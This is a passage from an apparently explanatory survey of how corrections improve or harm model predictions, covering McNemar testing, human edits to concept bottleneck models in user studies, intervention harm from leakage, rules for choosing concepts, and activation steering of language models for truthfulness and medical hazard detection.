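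Researchers should test whether a net gain could be chance by comparing the same cases before and after the edit. McNemar's test does this using only the cases that switched between right and wrong. If the edit has no net effect, each switch is as likely to correct a prediction as to spoil one. The "barbershop" edit described earlier corrected five predictions and spoiled two. Seven tosses of a fair coin give a split at least this uneven 45% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of a gain.

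That calculation is the exact version of the test. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends the mid-p version, which gives the observed split half its usual weight and lowers the 45% to 29%. Across 9,595 scenarios with no real effect, the mid-p version's false positive rate never exceeded 5%, while the exact version was so strict that it would miss many real effects. *evalci* nevertheless uses the exact version when fewer than 25 cases have switched. The choice can matter, since seven switches one way and one the other give a p-value of 0.070 with the exact version and 0.039 with mid-p.

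A confidence interval also shows how large the gain might be. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) uses a standard error of √(m + b − (m − b)²/n)/n, where m is the number of corrections, b the number of disruptions and n the number of cases. Its 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the net gain. For the barbershop edit on 100 images, the interval runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 8. For the mildest edits in the table, it is 5.3 ± 0.3 points on ImageNet and 6.7 ± 1.2 on CUB.

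McNemar's test means little for an experiment that edits only errors. Every switch is then a correction, so six switches are enough for a significant result.

Accuracy before and after the edit isn't enough to calculate a retained fraction either. Reitich illustrates this with the 2023 self-correction study by Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4's score fell from 191 to 183 out of 200 when it revised its answers without labels. The model could have corrected none of its nine errors and spoiled eight right answers, or corrected all nine and spoiled 17, so its correction rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. When the true labels prevented the model from revising right answers, its score rose to 195, so it must have corrected four errors and spoiled no right answers.

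## Bottleneck corrections made by real people

In most bottleneck experiments, the corrected concept values come from a dataset. In real use, a person supplies them and may misread a feature, overlook a wrong value or overwrite a correct one.

### When a concept is easier to judge than the label

The strongest case for bottlenecks is that a person can report a visible feature and leave the model to link it to the answer, as in the birdwatching example. Anyone can add up a hand of cards, but few people know the best blackjack move for every total. A dermatologist can likewise see that a patch of skin is scaly before deciding which disease it is.

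*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) includes two tasks that allow a rough check of whether the concepts are easier to judge than the label. In one, members of the public decided whether an email was legitimate or fraudulent, and the model's concepts included "time pressure" and "operational tone". In the other, they told two species of sparrow apart, with concepts such as "striped chest" and "white throat". Without help, people classified 76% of the emails and 73% of the birds correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Two of the researchers judged the concepts independently and agreed on 90% of them for the birds but only 74% for the emails.

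A sparrow's stripes therefore seem easier to judge than its species, while an email's tone seems about as hard to judge as whether the email is a fraud. This comparison is rough, because agreement is not accuracy and the researchers knew the concepts better than the participants did. The bird images were also unusually clear. The researchers chose photographs that showed all six concepts and checked the values by hand, because the collection assigns labels by species, so a photograph can be labeled as showing a striped chest even when it shows only the bird's back.

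### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues randomly assigned 705 people to one of four conditions: no support, the model's predicted label, the label with six concepts, or the same display with concepts that people could switch on and off to see whether the label changed. Each person classified ten items. The model was wrong about two of them, and nobody told the participants which two.

People edited wrong concept values more often than right ones, at rates of 33% against 5% for birds and 22% against 9% for emails. Each concept has only two values, so every edit either fixes a wrong value or spoils a right one. By the break-even formula for correction and disruption, edits at these rates make the concepts more accurate overall only if the model gets more than 13% of the bird concepts or 29% of the email concepts wrong. The model's reported precision and recall on 1,000 test emails imply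 that it got about 10% of the concepts wrong. At that error rate, people would spoil nearly four email concepts for each one they fixed. Some of the edits were probably experiments rather than corrections, since the instructions invited people to explore how the label would change.

Final accuracy on emails was 76% without support, 81% with the label, 83% with the concepts and 83% with editable concepts. On birds it was 73%, 79%, 82% and 83%, in the same order. Most of the benefit therefore came from seeing the model's output, and being able to edit the concepts added at most one percentage point.

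Editing failed to help with emails partly because of the participants, but also because even perfect corrections would have barely improved the model's accuracy. The email model classifies 92.3% of the test emails correctly when it uses its own concept predictions, and about 93% when it is given the true value of every concept.

On bird images, people who could edit the model's concepts gave the right answer for 60% of the images the model misclassified and 89% of those it classified correctly. If their answers count as the edited output, the correction rate is 60% and the disruption rate is 11%. When 20% of the model's predictions are wrong, the net gain over the model alone is about 3 percentage points, which is 27% of what the same people would have gained by reconsidering only the model's errors. The gain would disappear if the model were right more than about 85% of the time.

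About a third of the people who could edit never did. The rest classified 86% of the birds correctly, significantly more than the 79% among people who saw only the label. But the people who edited did so by choice, and they may have been more careful from the start. Bogani and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because leaving out the non-editors brought no comparable improvement on emails. It could still explain part of it, since extra care may help more when the relevant features are easy to see.

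### Dermatologists and Blackjack players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two earlier studies of experts and lay people. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images as malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. They saw a bottleneck model's diagnosis and 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", each with a slider. Half also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. The model correctly diagnosed 88% of its test images but only 70% of the images in the study.

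Seven of the twelve participants made a total of 93 edits, on 32 of the 120 image readings. Furby and colleagues classed an edit as an error correction if the person changed the concept only once and moved its slider almost all the way to "present" or "absent". They classed all other edits as exploring how the model responds. This gave 48 corrections and 45 exploratory edits. Participants without saliency maps made all 48 corrections, while those with maps made only 11 edits, all exploratory. The rule may misclassify some edits, since a doctor who is fairly sure of a correction might move the slider only partway.

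People who made edits diagnosed 78.6% of the images correctly, compared with 78.0% for those who did not. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.46).

In the lay study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of Blackjack, the last 14 with a model's advice. The concepts described the cards, such as the player's total and the dealer's first card, and a published strategy guide defined the best move. One model chose the best move 98.9% of the time. The other chose it 81.3% of the time, because the researchers had trained it on cards with differently styled aces and sevens. Four groups of 13 people used each model: the first saw only the suggested move, the second also saw the concepts, the third could edit the concepts, and the fourth could edit them and see saliency maps.

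Of the 52 people who could edit, 23 did so. They made 243 edits on 60 moves. Of these edits, 83 were corrections and 160 were exploration. Most corrections went to the model that needed them more, with 72 of the 83 made on the less accurate model. Over the session, people made fewer edits to correctly predicted concepts, but they kept making about two edits per move when the model had predicted a concept incorrectly.

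| Support | Best moves, accurate model | Best moves, less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Editable concepts, never edited | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Editable concepts, edited | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Editable concepts and maps, never edited | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Editable concepts and maps, edited | 83.4% | 86.6% |

People played better when they saw the model's concepts than when they saw only its suggested move (p = 0.042). Editing the concepts did not significantly improve play, whether Furby and colleagues compared editors with people who could have edited but didn't (p = 0.195) or with the groups that had no sliders (p = 0.27). The largest difference in favour of editing, 84.3% against 75.7%, appeared when the cards were readable but the model misread them, which is where dividing the work between person and model should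 help most. But this difference comes from one group of 13 people who decided for themselves whether to edit.

Furby and colleagues also found that human edits maintained or raised the precision and recall of the concepts on the skin images and with the less accurate Blackjack model, but only that Blackjack model's advice clearly improved. The more accurate Blackjack model had already identified 99.8% of the concepts correctly, and its advice got worse as people made more edits.

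Furby and colleagues suggest that the models weigh concepts differently from people, so more accurate concepts need not lead to a better answer. Exploration may also explain much of the result. With the accurate Blackjack model, 73 of the 84 edits were exploratory, and people trying out values will often enter wrong ones. On the skin images, only 14 of the 93 edits changed the model's diagnosis, so the rest could not have affected its accuracy.

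Blackjack players agreed with the model on 86.7% of the moves where they edited its concepts and 77.1% of the others (p = 0.041), but their accuracy was not significantly higher when they edited. The 86.7% figure includes agreement with any suggestion the model made during editing, and each edit could produce another suggestion. On those 60 moves, players matched the model's first suggestion 46 times and its last one 50 times. A player who edits concepts until the model suggests the move they already favoured will agree with it more often without playing any better. Furby and colleagues treat agreement as a sign of trust and warn that editing can make people trust a model too much.

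The small samples limit what these studies can show. All the tests were one-tailed, so they checked for a difference in only one direction, which makes significance easier to reach. The dermatologists had only one image per case and no patient history, and the researchers had picked two conditions that look clearly different. Bogani and colleagues add that sliders are a confusing way to enter yes/no facts, and that the skin study had no group without editing, so it can't separate the effect of editing from the effect of the model's advice.

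### Other tests with users

Calculating what fraction of the gain from true corrections is retained when people make the corrections requires both kinds of correction on the same cases, and neither pair of studies reports both. The synthetic-data results from *Measuring What Matters*, described earlier, allow this calculation for its "expert" condition. In the standard bottleneck model, expert corrections retained 52% of the gain from true values with at most one correction per case, and 40% with up to three. Corrections from a language model retained 7% with at most one correction per case.

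People did better with a document recommender that Mysore and colleagues tested in 2023. It described each user's interests as a set of concepts the user could edit. According to Furby and colleagues, editing improved recommendation accuracy by 20–47% over the initial concept values. Users know their own interests best, and they can correct the concepts without already knowing which documents the system should recommend.

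Furby and colleagues also describe an image-labelling study in which some participants could choose which parts of a picture the model should focus on. These participants labelled 72.68% of the images correctly, compared with 73.57% for those who saw fixed predictions. Participants often agreed with the model whether it was right or wrong.

### Uncertain and wrong corrections

Collins, Raman and colleagues had already questioned the assumption of a perfect overseer in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023). They asked 89 crowdworkers to describe two birds each. For each of 28 features, such as beak shape, the workers gave a probability to every value they thought plausible. They tended to underestimate the probabilities of unlikely values and overestimate those of likely ones, and their most common answers were 0 and 100. When the researchers entered these beliefs into a bottleneck-type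 model, some corrected wrong predictions and others made right predictions wrong.

Older annotations of the same bird collection record confidence only in words such as "probably". Collins and colleagues found that the number they substituted for "probably" could greatly change the model's accuracy. The model was also much more accurate when they combined the annotations of all birds of a species than when they used one annotator's description of the pictured bird. Combining annotations removes individual mistakes, but it also requires knowing the species, so part of the advantage may come from oracle information.

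The simulated edits to *REC-CBM*, the model that grades students' answers, show how much a careless overseer could lower grading accuracy. True rubric judgements raise accuracy by about 5 percentage points on short computer science answers, 6 on essays and 3 on reading comprehension. Replacing the largest number of judgements with random values lowers it by about 33, 34 and 44 points, respectively. The retained fraction for random edits is therefore about −650% on the short answers and even lower on reading comprehension.

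Suppose a teacher enters true judgements for some students and random ones for the rest. On the short answers, the edits would raise accuracy only if the teacher guessed for fewer than about 13% of students. The limit is about 15% for essays and 6% for reading comprehension. Real teachers should do less damage when unsure, because they can leave a judgement alone. The experiments also replace the judgements the model is most confident about, which a teacher would have less reason to change.

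Mistakes can enter through the labels used to train the model, before anyone makes a correction. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped each yes/no concept label in the bird training data with a fixed probability. The table gives the resulting model's accuracy after they replaced every predicted concept with its true value.

| Training labels flipped | Accuracy after correcting every concept |
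|---|---|
| 0% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 53.1% |

The experiment uses Koh and colleagues' species-level values, and a complete set of these nearly identifies the species, so the 99.8% is less impressive than it looks. At 40% noise, even with this much help, the model stays well below the 74.3% that the cleanly trained model achieves with no corrections. The stage that predicts the species from the concepts also learned from the flipped labels and gives informative concepts too little weight, which correcting its inputs doesn't fix.

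Park and colleagues also deliberately entered wrong corrections. The model trained on clean labels lost little accuracy after a few of these, but models trained on noisy labels lost much more. An overseer correcting a badly trained model therefore has to be more accurate to improve its predictions.

Noise of 40% is probably extreme for visible features. If two annotators each make independent mistakes on 5% of yes/no concepts, they will disagree on about 10%, as Bogani and colleagues' annotators did for birds. The 26% disagreement on emails in that study corresponds to each annotator being wrong on about 15% of concepts. At 20% noise, the accuracy of Park and colleagues' model fell to 50.3% without corrections, but could still reach 95.7% with every concept corrected. Moderate noise therefore harms the model's own predictions far more than it limits what a perfect overseer could achieve.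 Real mistakes may do more harm than random flips, because annotators can share a misunderstanding of a concept.

Using a language model instead of human annotators can make a bottleneck less accurate. Park and colleagues had ChatGPT fill in the concepts for each species. Its labels matched the human-made ones only 21.8% of the time by their measure, and a bottleneck trained on them reached 68.5% accuracy, 5.8 percentage points lower than with the human-made labels.

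Noisy labels also harm some concepts much more than others. At 40% noise, the model still predicted most concepts with 98.6% accuracy, but for a minority accuracy fell to 39.6%, worse than tossing a coin. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the prediction all belonged to this minority.

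## Choosing what to correct in a bottleneck, and checking that it helps

Bottleneck models that identify birds often use 112 concepts, far more than a person could check for every photograph. An overseer therefore has to choose a few, and needs some reason to think that correcting only those will improve the answer. There are several ways to choose without knowing the right answer. Being sure that the corrections will help is harder, because even an accurate correction can make a prediction worse.

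### Choosing which concepts to check

*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compared six rules for ranking concepts. After a rule picked a concept, the experiment replaced that concept's predicted value with the true one.

| Rule | What it puts first | Does the ranking need true values? |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any concept | No |
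| Uncertainty | Concepts with a predicted probability closest to 50% | No |
| Contribution | Concepts whose predicted values most affect the label scores | No |
| Expected change | Concepts whose correction is likely to change the label prediction most | No |
| Expected certainty | Concepts whose correction is likely to make the label prediction most certain | No |
| Concept error | Concepts whose predicted values are furthest from the true ones | Yes |

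The expected-change rule averages how much the prediction would change under each possible value of a concept, weighted by the model's probability for that value. Suppose a model gives "hooked beak" a probability of 90%. Setting it to "absent" would shift the probability of the predicted species by 60 percentage points, and setting it to "present" would shift it by 5. The expected change is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 5 = 10.5 points. "Black wings" has a probability of 50%, but either value would shift the prediction by only 2 points. The uncertainty rule therefore ranks the wings first, while the expected-change rule ranks the beak first. Shin and colleagues calculate the change using a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions instead of percentage points.

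On birds, halving the model's error took 43 corrections in random order and 12 with the uncertainty rule. The advantage is smaller when a person can correct several concepts at once. The bird concepts fall into 28 groups, such as the possible beak colours, and a person who looks at the beak can fill in that whole group. Halving the error took 11 groups in random order and 7 with the uncertainty rule. On skin images, the expected-change rule did best, but its lead over random choice was smaller than the leads on birds.

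The concept-error rule did very well on every dataset, probably partly because it catches concepts that the model gets confidently wrong. If the model gives "hooked beak" a probability of 99.9% and the beak is straight, the uncertainty rule puts that concept near the bottom of the list. The expected-change rule also ranks it low, because it multiplies the large effect of "absent" by 0.1%.

Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, rank small groups of concepts instead of single ones. They approximate the model's second stage with 30 small decision trees, each using at most three yes/no tests on the predicted concepts. For each photograph, they find the trees whose output differs most between species and suggest checking the concepts those trees used. The concepts' true values are needed only for the corrections, not for the ranking.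 On photographs with different backgrounds from the training images, the tree version needed seven groups of corrections to reach the accuracy that the original second stage reached after 30. Better ranking is only part of the reason, since the trees also take corrections as 0 or 1, while the original stage takes typical values from the training data.

Their test on news articles and restaurant reviews relies more on knowing the right answer, because it started from misclassified texts and counted the rounds of correction until the prediction became right. In one review, the model predicted five stars where the customer gave four, partly because it wrongly detected the concept "Customer Expectations". As with the missing barbershop sign, a reader could notice this mistake but would first have to find the review.

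Researchers can also train a model to decide which concepts to hand over to an expert. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, mention one such approach, which Pugnana and colleagues designed for experts who make mistakes. Another option is to choose the concepts by a fixed rule and ask for help only when the label is uncertain. *Measuring What Matters* tests this on images of completed Sudoku boards. A board is valid if each of its 27 rows, columns and blocks contains every digit once, and these 27 conditions are the concepts. The model labels a board only when it is confident enough to meet a target of 99% accuracy. Otherwise, a person checks the conditions most likely to change its answer.

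With hard-to-read images, a standard bottleneck labelled 58.8% of boards unaided and 70.6% once simulated people had checked up to three conditions on each uncertain board. An ordinary network without concepts labelled 4.3%. When people checked all 27 conditions on the uncertain boards, the share rose to 88.5%, but they also had more to check. After subtracting the share of conditions that people had to check, the saving was 66.6% in both cases. The simulated people always gave the true values, which is a mild assumption because anyone can check a row of digits without knowing whether the whole board is valid.

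### Reusing past corrections

Most experiments use a correction once and discard it. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) adds a memory to the model so that corrections can be reused. When someone corrects a case, the memory stores the corrected concept values and the activations that led to the wrong ones. For a new case, the model finds the stored mistake with the most similar activations and applies the same correction if the distance between them is below a threshold. The researchers use labelled data to set this threshold as high as they can without lowering accuracy. Applying a stored correction therefore requires the right answers to past cases, but not to the new one.

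The memory can also be used only to detect likely mistakes, so that a person can supply new corrections. Steinmann and colleagues tested both uses on a model that classifies handwritten digits as odd or even, with the digit itself as the concept. In the unbalanced version, they removed 95% of the nines from the training data. In the coloured version, the training images contained a misleading colour cue. The table shows how much of the gap to 100% accuracy each use closed.

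| Test | Accuracy uncorrected | Accuracy with reused corrections | Share of possible gain, reused | Share of possible gain, fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced digits | 91.2% | 94.0% | 32% | 70% |
| Coloured digits | 68.6% | 74.9% | 20% | 90% |

Reused corrections achieve less mainly because the memory misses most of the mistakes. It applied no correction to 64% of the errors on unbalanced digits and 73% of those on coloured digits. But it rarely applied corrections to right answers, doing so for 1.1% of them on unbalanced digits and 3.2% on coloured digits.

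The fresh corrections are less useful than they look. Anyone who can read the digit knows whether it is odd or even, so supplying the concept amounts to supplying the answer. Fresh corrections can also take a lot of work. On coloured digits, choosing images at random achieved 60% of the possible gain, which implies that someone would have had to check about 60% of the images.

The bird result is harder to interpret. Accuracy rose from 64.8% to 69.1%, but the experimenters had stored corrections for the original test photographs and reused them on altered copies, such as ones with added blur or noise. They also used the species-level concept values. The test therefore shows that the memory can match an altered photograph to the correction stored for the original, but not that a correction for one crow helps with another.

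A memory of this kind suits mistakes that repeat. When Steinmann and colleagues used ordinary digits, the few remaining errors were isolated cases, so the model could not reuse corrections. At detecting errors on these digits, the memory scored 0.65 and flagging low-confidence answers scored 0.93, where guessing scores 0.5. On coloured digits the memory did better, scoring 0.83 against 0.66 for low confidence. In both flawed digit sets, the stored corrections came from images without the flaw, so an overseer would need a labelled sample from the conditions in which the model is used.

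### Leakage and missing concepts

Every method so far assumes that entering a concept's true value improves the prediction. One reason it may not is leakage, where a concept score carries information about the label beyond the concept itself. For example, a model might score "black wings" at 0.83 for crows and 0.87 for cormorants. Both scores mean "probably black", but the second stage can learn to use the difference to tell the species apart. If an overseer correctly enters 1 to confirm that the wings are black, that difference disappears and the prediction may get worse.

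*Measuring What Matters* demonstrates this with images of two types of fictional robot. The researchers know the exact rule linking body parts to type. In some tests, a language model or an image model chose or labelled the concepts, as developers often have them do to save money. A standard bottleneck trained on machine-labelled concepts classified 71.9% of robots correctly. After the researchers corrected every concept, it classified 53.6% correctly, which is little better than guessing.

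To find out why, they rounded each of the model's concept scores to 0 or 1. Rounding doesn't change which concepts the model predicts are present, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount. The loss therefore came from overwriting the scores, whatever the new values were. True values did help more than rounded ones when the concepts came from the true rule or from annotators who had seen a sample of robots.

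Leakage tends to arise when the list of concepts is incomplete, because the model then needs another route for the missing information. Developers sometimes provide one deliberately by adding unnamed entries alongside the concepts. Without such a route, nobody can correct what is not on the list. In another robot test, the list included only the six foot shapes seen in training, and 40% of the test robots had a shape that was not on it. With every listed concept corrected, the standard bottleneck correctly classified 92% of the robots with familiar feet and 77% of the others. Three other architectures could pass extra information from the image to the label, but none did better than an ordinary network, even after perfect corrections.

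### Harm from correcting some of the concepts

Verghese and colleagues define intervention harm as R(S) − R(∅), where S is the set of concepts the overseer corrects. R(S) is the model's average task loss once those concepts have their true values, and R(∅) is its average task loss with no corrections. A positive value means that true corrections made predictions worse on average. They call this partial harm if S leaves some concepts uncorrected and endpoint harm if S includes all of them.

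They also prove that the harm can be arbitrarily large even when a model meets two conditions that Espinosa Zarlenga proposed in 2026 for leakage to be harmless. The unnamed entries must hold all the information about the label that the concepts lack, and the information about each concept must stay in that concept's own entry.

A small example shows the idea of the proof. Suppose a bird scores 1 point for black wings and 3 points for a hooked beak, and the model has to predict the total. Only "black wings" is on the list of concepts. The model stores the beak in an unnamed entry, as "same" if the beak's value matches the predicted value for the wings and "different" if it doesn't.

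For example, a bird with black wings and a straight beak has a true score of 1. The model wrongly predicts that the wings are not black. Both values are now "no", so the unnamed entry is "same" and the model predicts a score of 0, which is 1 point too low. An overseer then corrects the wings to "yes", but the unnamed entry is still "same". The second stage therefore treats the beak as hooked and predicts 1 + 3 = 4, which is 3 points too high. The correction has increased the squared error from 1 to 9.

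If the model gets the wings wrong for 10% of birds, correcting all those mistakes raises the average squared error from 0.1 to 0.9. Making the beak worth more points raises the error further, without limit. The example meets the second condition exactly, and it gets arbitrarily close to meeting the first as mistakes about the wings become rarer. The theorem shows that such a model can exist, but not how often training produces one.

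Verghese and colleagues tested corrections on trained models, using bird photographs with attributes recorded for each image. They drew up 80 lists of 50 concepts. For each list, they trained models that also had 32 unnamed entries, then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. The less the listed concepts explained about the species, the more harm corrections did.

One addition to training, the endpoint objective, penalises the loss that remains after every concept has been corrected. It changed the average effect of correcting every concept from a harm of 0.0198 to a benefit of 0.0019. But in 91.2% of correction orders, the average loss still rose above its uncorrected level at some point, and the largest harm from partial correction averaged 0.0054. A second addition, the monotonic objective, starts from random partly corrected states and penalises any single correction that increases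 the loss. Adding it cut the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the largest harm from partial correction to an average of 0.0004. Accuracy before correction stayed at about 78%.

The 91.2% is less alarming than it sounds, because an order counts as harmful if the average loss rises at any point by more than a hundred-millionth. Lai and colleagues measured an uncorrected loss of 0.739 in a similar set of bird models, so a harm of 0.0054 is less than 1% of that loss.

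### When less harm means less help

Lai and colleagues asked whether models trained to reduce harm benefit more from corrections. They split the effect of a correction into harm and useful gain. Harm is the average increase in loss over all cases, counting a case as zero if its loss didn't increase. Useful gain is the average decrease, calculated the same way. The loss after correction therefore equals the loss before it plus harm minus useful gain. Verghese and colleagues' measure combines the two, so increases in some cases cancel decreases in others.

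Harm can fall without any benefit to the overseer if the model responds less to corrections. Suppose corrections to one model produce a harm of 0.05 and a useful gain of 0.20, lowering the loss by 0.15. A second model that responds half as strongly might have a harm of 0.025 and a useful gain of 0.10, so its loss would fall by only 0.075. A model that ignored corrections completely would have no harm and no useful gain.

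When harm is measured as the increase in a model's loss after a partial correction, it can also be lower because the model's loss was higher to begin with. For example, a model whose loss rises from 0.50 to 0.52 has a harm of 0.02, while one whose loss stays at 0.53 has a harm of zero, even though its predictions are worse both before and after the correction.

The first effect appeared in the breast-ultrasound data, where the model predicts whether a lesion is malignant. Lai and colleagues compared two ways of training on partly corrected cases. One minimises the average loss over the possible corrections, and the other minimises the loss for the worst of them. Both models had the same starting predictions, so only their responses to corrections could differ. The table shows how worst-case training changed the results when the training and test images came from the same collection.

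| Image collection | Harm removed | Useful gain lost | Net increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private250 | 0.0081 | 0.0173 | 0.0092 |
| BUSI647 | 0.0202 | 0.0390 | 0.0188 |
| BUS-BRA | 0.0390 | 0.0731 | 0.0340 |

In all 21 comparisons, across every combination of training and test collections, worst-case training reduced gain by more than it reduced harm. The comparisons share images and models, so they are not independent. In a further test, the researchers chose between models by either harm or loss, then corrected two groups of descriptors per case. Choosing by harm rather than loss meant that fewer wrong diagnoses became right, by 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points of all cases.

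The clinical result is tentative. The models predicted the descriptors poorly, and the extra loss arose only where their predictions were poor. One of the comparisons reversed with a different shared starting point. The loss also rose on 146 held-out cases, but the confidence interval included zero.

The second effect appeared on birds, where Lai and colleagues again compared endpoint training alone with endpoint training plus the monotonic objective. Before the comparison, they adjusted each model's overall confidence using separate data.

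| Measure | Change from adding the monotonic objective |
|---|---|
| Correction orders with a harmful point | −39.5 percentage points |
| Largest partial harm | −0.0039 |
| Accuracy before correction | −0.06 percentage points |
| Loss before correction | +0.0049 |
| Loss after some corrections | +0.0047 |
| Loss after all corrections | +0.0054 |

The reduction in harm that Verghese and colleagues reported is therefore real, but the loss was higher at every stage for all 80 lists of concepts. Nearly all of the increase was present before any correction. To isolate the objective's effect on how the model responds to corrections, Lai and colleagues froze the starting predictions and retrained only the part that produces this response. With the monotonic objective, a single correction did 8.5% as much harm as without it, but brought only 9.3% as much useful gain.

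Shrinking the endpoint model's response to each correction, typically to about 13% of its original size, gave a similar result without the monotonic objective. It matched the monotonic model's largest partial harm and had a lower loss throughout. The differences in loss were small and accuracy hardly changed, so the monotonic objective does little harm to performance here, but it doesn't make corrections more useful either.

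An earlier method shows the same pattern. In *Learning to Receive Help*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Collins and colleagues train models with corrections in mind. When Lai and colleagues audited the method on bird data, it reduced the share of harmful correction orders by 12.6 percentage points but raised the loss after partial corrections by 0.012.

*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* reports that the bottlenecks that gain more from right corrections also lose more from wrong ones. How strongly a model should respond to corrections therefore depends on how often the people correcting it are mistaken.

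### Checking that a correction helped

After correcting a few concepts, an overseer sees a new prediction and confidence level, but neither shows whether the prediction improved. In the wings and beak example, the predicted score moves from 0 to 4, and only someone who knows that the true score is 1 can tell that it moved too far. A model can also become more confident in a wrong answer. An overseer who doesn't know the true label can't use the measures of harm and gain above, because they all compare the output with that label.

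An overseer can test the model on past cases with known labels, making as many corrections as they would in real use. Correcting every concept is a poor substitute, because a model can do well when all its concepts are corrected but worse when only some are. The test should record correction and disruption rates, along with accuracy before and after the corrections, so that a model doesn't score well just because its predictions don't respond to corrections or its initial accuracy was low.

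The rounding test from *Measuring What Matters* can also be adapted into a check that needs no labels. The overseer can enter the model's own answers for a new case as if they were corrections. If the prediction changes, the model was relying on information in the scores other than the concepts, and true corrections would erase that information too. An unchanged prediction is weaker evidence, since unnamed entries can still cause problems.

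With synthetic data, researchers can find out why a correction fails, because they know every true value and can change one thing at a time. In the robot tests, the simulated expert's corrections retained much more of the possible gain than the language model's, although each got 80% of the concepts right. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped the two sets of answers for that concept alone, the gains swapped too. An overseer's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful their corrections will be.

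In a second robot test, the researchers added a rule that a well-meaning developer might add, barring the model from counting knees as evidence against a robot type. In practice, this made the model ignore knees altogether. Since it could detect knees no better than by guessing, ignoring them raised its accuracy before correction, and the change would have passed an ordinary accuracy check. But correcting every concept then added only 1 to 2 percentage points, compared with about 8 for the unrestricted model, which ended up more accurate. The same may happen in real tasks that share the mechanism, but the benchmark simplifies those tasks, so its accuracy figures may be too optimistic.

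## Steering language models away from wrong answers

Most language models have no layer of named concepts for a person to correct, so researchers have tried steering them with directions built from questions with known answers. An overseer can apply such a direction while the model answers a new question, even without knowing the right answer.

### Building a direction from labelled answers

The standard recipe comes from *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023). Its test bed was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The edits target attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from one word to another. For the model LLaMA-7B, the steps were:

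1. Pair each question with several true and false answers, which gives 5,918 labelled pairs.
2. Run each pair through the model and record every head's activations at the last word.
3. Train a probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones, and keep the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time.
4. For each of these heads, subtract the average activations for false answers from the average for true answers.
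5. While the model writes a new answer, add this direction to the head's output at every word. The strength was 15 times the normal spread of activations along the direction.

Li and colleagues tested the directions built from each half of the questions on the other half, and used 81 questions to choose the steering strength and the number of attention heads to steer. An overseer with old, marked questions could do the same.

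The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by always replying "I have no comment". Steering raised LLaMA-7B's score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while steering in a random direction raised it only to 31.2%. Steering also raised the scores of two models trained to follow instructions, Alpaca (from 32.5% to 65.1%) and Vicuna (from 51.5% to 74.0%). The test includes questions the models already answered truthfully, so these gains already account for any answers that steering made worse.

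Some of the improvement came from giving less informative answers. Vicuna's share of truthful answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but judging by the scores, its share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. When LLaMA-7B ranked given answers instead of writing its own, steering raised the share of questions on which it put a truthful answer first only from 25.7% to 28.8%. The same directions raised accuracy on three other question sets by 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points. When 5% of the questions had labels, putting examples in the prompt scored 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for steering.

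### Four methods on medical triage

Basu and colleagues tested whether this kind of edit could correct dangerous mistakes, using 400 short case descriptions. A physician wrote 200 of them, of which 132 described hazards of 18 kinds, such as drug interactions, and 68 were harmless. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, and only 12 described hazards. Three physicians decided the correct label for each case.

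Two models were prompted to identify any hazard in each message and recommend what to do about it. A keyword search then counted a hazard as detected if the reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". Steerling-8B, a language model with a bottleneck of 33,732 medical concepts, detected 51 of the 144 hazards, while Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model, detected 65.

Basu and colleagues edited Steerling by setting 20 concepts related to the hazard to fixed values. For Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder and set the 20 features most associated with hazards to their average values in detected cases. They also subtracted Qwen's average activations for missed hazards from its average for detected hazards, then added the difference to its activations as it wrote its reply. They called this "activation patching" when they did it at layer 22 and "truthfulness separator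 vector steering" at layer 23. The two methods are nearly identical, so their similar results are not independent evidence.

The table gives the results on hazards. The concept experiments cover only the hazards written by the physician.

| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards spoiled | Net gain | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 | −47% |
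| Hazard concepts set to a high value from detected cases | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | −5 | −26% |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 | −12% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 | Undefined |
| Random autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 | Undefined |
| Patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 | 0% |
| Patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 | 69% |
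| Vector steering, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 | 0% |
| Vector steering, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 | 79% |
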